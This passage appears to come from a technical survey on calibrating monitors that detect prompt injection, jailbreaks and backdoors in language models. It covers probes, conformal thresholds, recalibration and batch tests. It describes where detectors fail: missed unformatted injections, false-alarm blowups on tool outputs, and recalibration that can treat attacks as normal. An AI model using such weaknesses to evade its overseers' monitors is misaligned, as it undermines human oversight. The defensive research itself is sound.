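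| Controls subtracted | AUROC | Attacks detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 38% |
| One | 0.93 | 68% |
| Average of four | 0.97 | 85% |

Comparing a conversation with a control assumes that both have exactly the same baseline, which would be hard to arrange. If the conversation under test is about hacking, a control that includes a request for a working exploit contains the anomaly itself, while one that only discusses choosing passwords may have a different baseline. To test for cumulative drift, the control would also need the same number of turns. A person or another language model would have to write the control, and the monitored model would have to process it.

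Matched controls are easier to use in training, where nobody has to produce one for each new input. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this on six open models acting as agents in simulated banking, office, Slack and travel applications. Probes are usually trained to distinguish the moment after an agent reads an injection from other moments in attacked runs. On such data, a classifier that used only position in the conversation and text lengths reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without using the model.

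They therefore added two kinds of harmless example. A "clean twin" is the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a "look-alike" has the injection's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They also added attacks without that formatting. The table shows medians over the six models, with the alarm threshold set at a probability of 0.5. The middle column uses the new classifier on the old data, to separate the effect of the classifier from that of the examples.

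| Measure | Standard probe | New classifier, old data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar applications: AUROC, attack against twin | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Familiar applications: twins flagged | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Familiar applications: look-alikes flagged | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| New applications: AUROC, attack against twin | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| New applications: twins flagged | 70% | 39% | 6% |
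| New applications: unformatted attacks caught | 95% | 89% | 58% |

The matched examples clearly help in familiar applications. In new applications, they reduce false alarms but barely improve how attacks rank against their twins, and the probe misses many more unformatted attacks. It still ranks those attacks above their twins more reliably than the standard probe does (0.85 compared with 0.78), so many of the misses are due to the threshold.

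Matched controls in testing can also change which detector looks best. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods that use internal states, none of them based on activation deltas, using benign prompts in the same template as the attacks. A probe for exposure to injections performed best on Qwen3.6-35B, with an AUROC of 0.836, and worst on Gemma-4-26B, with 0.683.

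### Thresholds from normal scores

The simplest way to set a threshold is to take a percentile of the scores on normal inputs. With 200 scores and a target false positive rate of 10%, we raise an alarm when a new score exceeds the 20th-highest. If the new input comes from the same distribution, a false alarm occurs with probability $20/201$, averaged over possible calibration sets. For any one calibration set, the actual rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 14%. For a target of 1%, we would use the second-highest score, and the plausible range would be 0.1% to 2.8%.

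Calibration scores need to come from inputs that were not used to fit the null model. Suppose we fit a Mahalanobis distance to 200 Gaussian inputs with 32 numbers each, without shrinkage. Those 200 inputs have an average squared distance of 31.8, but new normal inputs average 38.6, because the fitted mean and covariance adapt to the inputs used to fit them. A threshold based on the original 200 scores would therefore flag too many new normal inputs.

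Leave-one-out calibration avoids this without setting any data aside, but only if every step that learns from the data excludes the held-out input. Min and colleagues use this method in part.

Another option is to fit the null model on one part of the normal data and compute calibration scores on the rest. Conformal anomaly detection, which *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) describes for language-model agents, uses these scores to compute a p-value for each new input. It uses the same formula that Rateike and colleagues apply to single activation values, but counts the calibration scores $s_1, \dots, s_m$ that are at least as high as the new input's score $s$. An alarm at $p \leq 0.10$ flags a normal input with probability at most 10%. With 200 calibration scores, this is the same as setting the alarm threshold at the 20th-highest score.

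The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration inputs and the new input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. Under exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, whether or not the activations are Gaussian. The guarantee covers only false alarms, so a detector that produced random numbers would also satisfy it.

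It also holds only on average over normal inputs. If 90% of the traffic is small talk and 10% is questions about computer security, an overall false positive rate of 5% could mean 0% for small talk and 50% for security.

### Recalibration after a baseline shift

A baseline shift breaks exchangeability, because a new normal score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. In the earlier example, raising all scores by one standard deviation increased the false positive rate from 5% to 26%. The same shift raises a 1% rate to 9% and a 0.1% rate to 1.8%, so the relative increase is largest at the strictest thresholds.

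Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured such differences for detectors that read text instead of activations. At one fixed threshold, the detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of harmless web pages, 1.2% of harmless emails, and 30.1% and 66.9% of harmless tool outputs in two agent benchmarks. Tool outputs are the records and confirmations that an agent's software returns, and a calibration set of ordinary prose would rarely include them.

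Scores can shift even when the inputs stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) varied the temperature and quantisation (the numerical precision of the weights) of eight small models after calibration. Testing only under the original settings substantially overstated the reliability of the models' conformal guarantees. Quantisation changes the activations too, so an operator should recalibrate an activation detector whenever the quantisation changes.

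The most direct remedy is to set a separate threshold for each kind of input. But if we divide 200 calibration inputs evenly among ten kinds, each has only 20, and the smallest possible p-value is $1/21$, or almost 5%. The operator also needs to know which kind a new input belongs to. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate this. In a test on detecting hallucinations, both standard conformal prediction and the adapted version came close to the target detection rate on average, but the adapted version's rate varied less as the mix of inputs changed. Its guarantee depends on how well calibrated the classifier is.

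Kale and Vishwanath tested recalibration on new applications by setting the threshold to flag 1% of each application's own normal tool outputs. The table shows the median share of successful attacks detected.

| Detector | Threshold from training applications | Threshold from new application |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, matched data | 38% | 87% |
| Standard probe | 80% | 87% |
| Probe with matched data | 82% | 74% |

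Recalibration restores the intended false alarm rate and can raise or lower the detection rate. The text classifier's original threshold was far too strict for the new applications. For the probe with matched data, recalibration lowered the detection rate, which suggests that the original threshold had flagged more than 1% of normal outputs.

Weighted conformal prediction keeps the old calibration scores but gives more weight to inputs that have become more common. The weight $w(x)$ is the probability density of an input in current use divided by its density in the calibration data, and the p-value becomes

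$$p = \frac{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \geq s]}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose the calibration set has 90 English inputs and 10 French ones, and the traffic is now half French. Each English input gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 \approx 0.56$ and each French one a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. The ten French scores supply half the total weight, and the calibration set is about as informative as 36 equally weighted inputs. If the calibration set had contained no French inputs, reweighting could not have corrected for the shift.

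The density ratio for whole prompts is unknown. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) calls weighting "fundamentally limited" for high-dimensional inputs like these. In a single-author preprint, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) estimated the weights by training a classifier on safety classifiers' internal representations to tell calibration inputs from new ones. For three of the four safety classifiers, this classifier separated the two sets perfectly, so every calibration input received the same minimum weight and the reweighting had no effect.

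After the inputs changed over time, reducing the representations to 32 dimensions raised coverage by 33 percentage points for the safety classifier Llama Guard and 20.5 for ShieldGemma. Coverage is the share of prediction sets that include the correct label. Leong didn't repeat the measurement for other kinds of shift, and the method with estimated weights has no formal guarantee.

Recalibrating on recent traffic also risks treating attacks as normal. Suppose 5% of recent inputs are attacks, and the detector scores all of them above every normal input. A threshold that flags the top 1% of that traffic would catch only a fifth of the attacks. Someone therefore has to check the new calibration data for attacks, or at least the highest-scoring part.

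### How many alarms are real

Even a well-calibrated threshold can produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and flags 15% of normal inputs, about the rate of Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting in several of its backdoor tests. If one input in 1,000 is an attack, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.001}{0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.15 \times 0.999} \approx 0.0066$$

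A million inputs include 1,000 attacks, and the detector catches 990 of them. It also flags 149,850 normal inputs, so only about 0.7% of its alarms are real. Reducing false positives would raise that share much more than catching the remaining ten attacks.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million inputs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 149,850 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
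| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |

A false positive rate of 0.1% is hard to calibrate because it requires many normal inputs. With conformal p-values, an alarm at that level is impossible with fewer than 999 normal inputs, and with exactly 999 the threshold depends on a single score. Determining the rate to within about 10% requires 100 normal scores above the threshold, and therefore around 100,000 normal inputs.

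The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per output or per task. In Liu's tests, the text detector PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs in one benchmark, but 59.8% of tasks contained at least one flagged output. If a single alarm stops the task, users notice the per-task rate.

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter for a slower check. Kale and Vishwanath estimated how much checking this would require if 1% of tool outputs carried an attack, a rate they say is higher than estimates for web pages. In familiar applications, with the alarm threshold at a probability of 0.5, the standard probe sends 315,000 of every million outputs to the second check, while the probe with matched data sends 74,000. At one second each, these checks would take about 88 hours and 21 hours, respectively.

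Their estimate assumes that the second check catches every attack it receives. In the example with one attack per 1,000 inputs, a second check that caught 99% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless inputs would raise the share of real alarms from 0.7% to about 40%, if its errors were independent of the first detector's. If both detectors react to the same harmless formatting, the improvement will be smaller.

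### Testing a batch of inputs

Some attacks consist of many queries, none of which stands out enough to trigger an alarm. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) therefore compares the hidden states for a whole batch of incoming prompts with those for an attack-free reference set, to test whether both could come from the same distribution. The test in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) is instead for detecting changes in a model's behaviour, for instance after fine-tuning.

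To see what a batch can gain, suppose normal scores are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacks raise the score by 3. If a fraction $\pi$ of $n$ inputs are attacks, the batch average rises by $3\pi$. The standard deviation of that average is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the rise in standard deviations is

$$z = 3\pi\sqrt{n}$$

With 10,000 inputs and 1% attacks, $z = 3$, which would be a clear sign of a change. With 0.1% attacks, $z$ is only 0.3, and we would need a million inputs, 100 times as many, to reach 3.

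A test that concentrates on high scores can do much better than one based on the average score. Among 10,000 normal inputs, we expect 13.5 scores above 3. If 1% of the inputs are attacks, we expect about 63, an excess of almost 14 standard deviations. The best statistic depends on how the attacks differ from normal inputs, which the operator doesn't know in advance. The 2026 test is adaptive rather than based on a fixed rule, and it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests on a set of jailbreaks for Llama 3.

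An alarm for a batch does not by itself show which inputs caused it. In the example, 50 of the 63 high scores belong to attacks, but another 50 attacks score below 3. The 2026 test also returns the activation features that differ between the batch and the reference. An investigator could rank the inputs by these features, but would again need a threshold for individual inputs. A batch test also needs enough inputs before it can run, so it is better suited to investigating a campaign of attacks than to stopping the first attack.

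Large batches are also sensitive to harmless changes. If every normal score rises by 0.03, the average of 10,000 inputs moves as much as if 1% of them were attacks. Leong found a related problem with a test that compared the latest safety-classifier scores with a fixed reference. Without recalibration on representative inputs, the test's false alarm rate on mixed traffic was 5.4 times as high.
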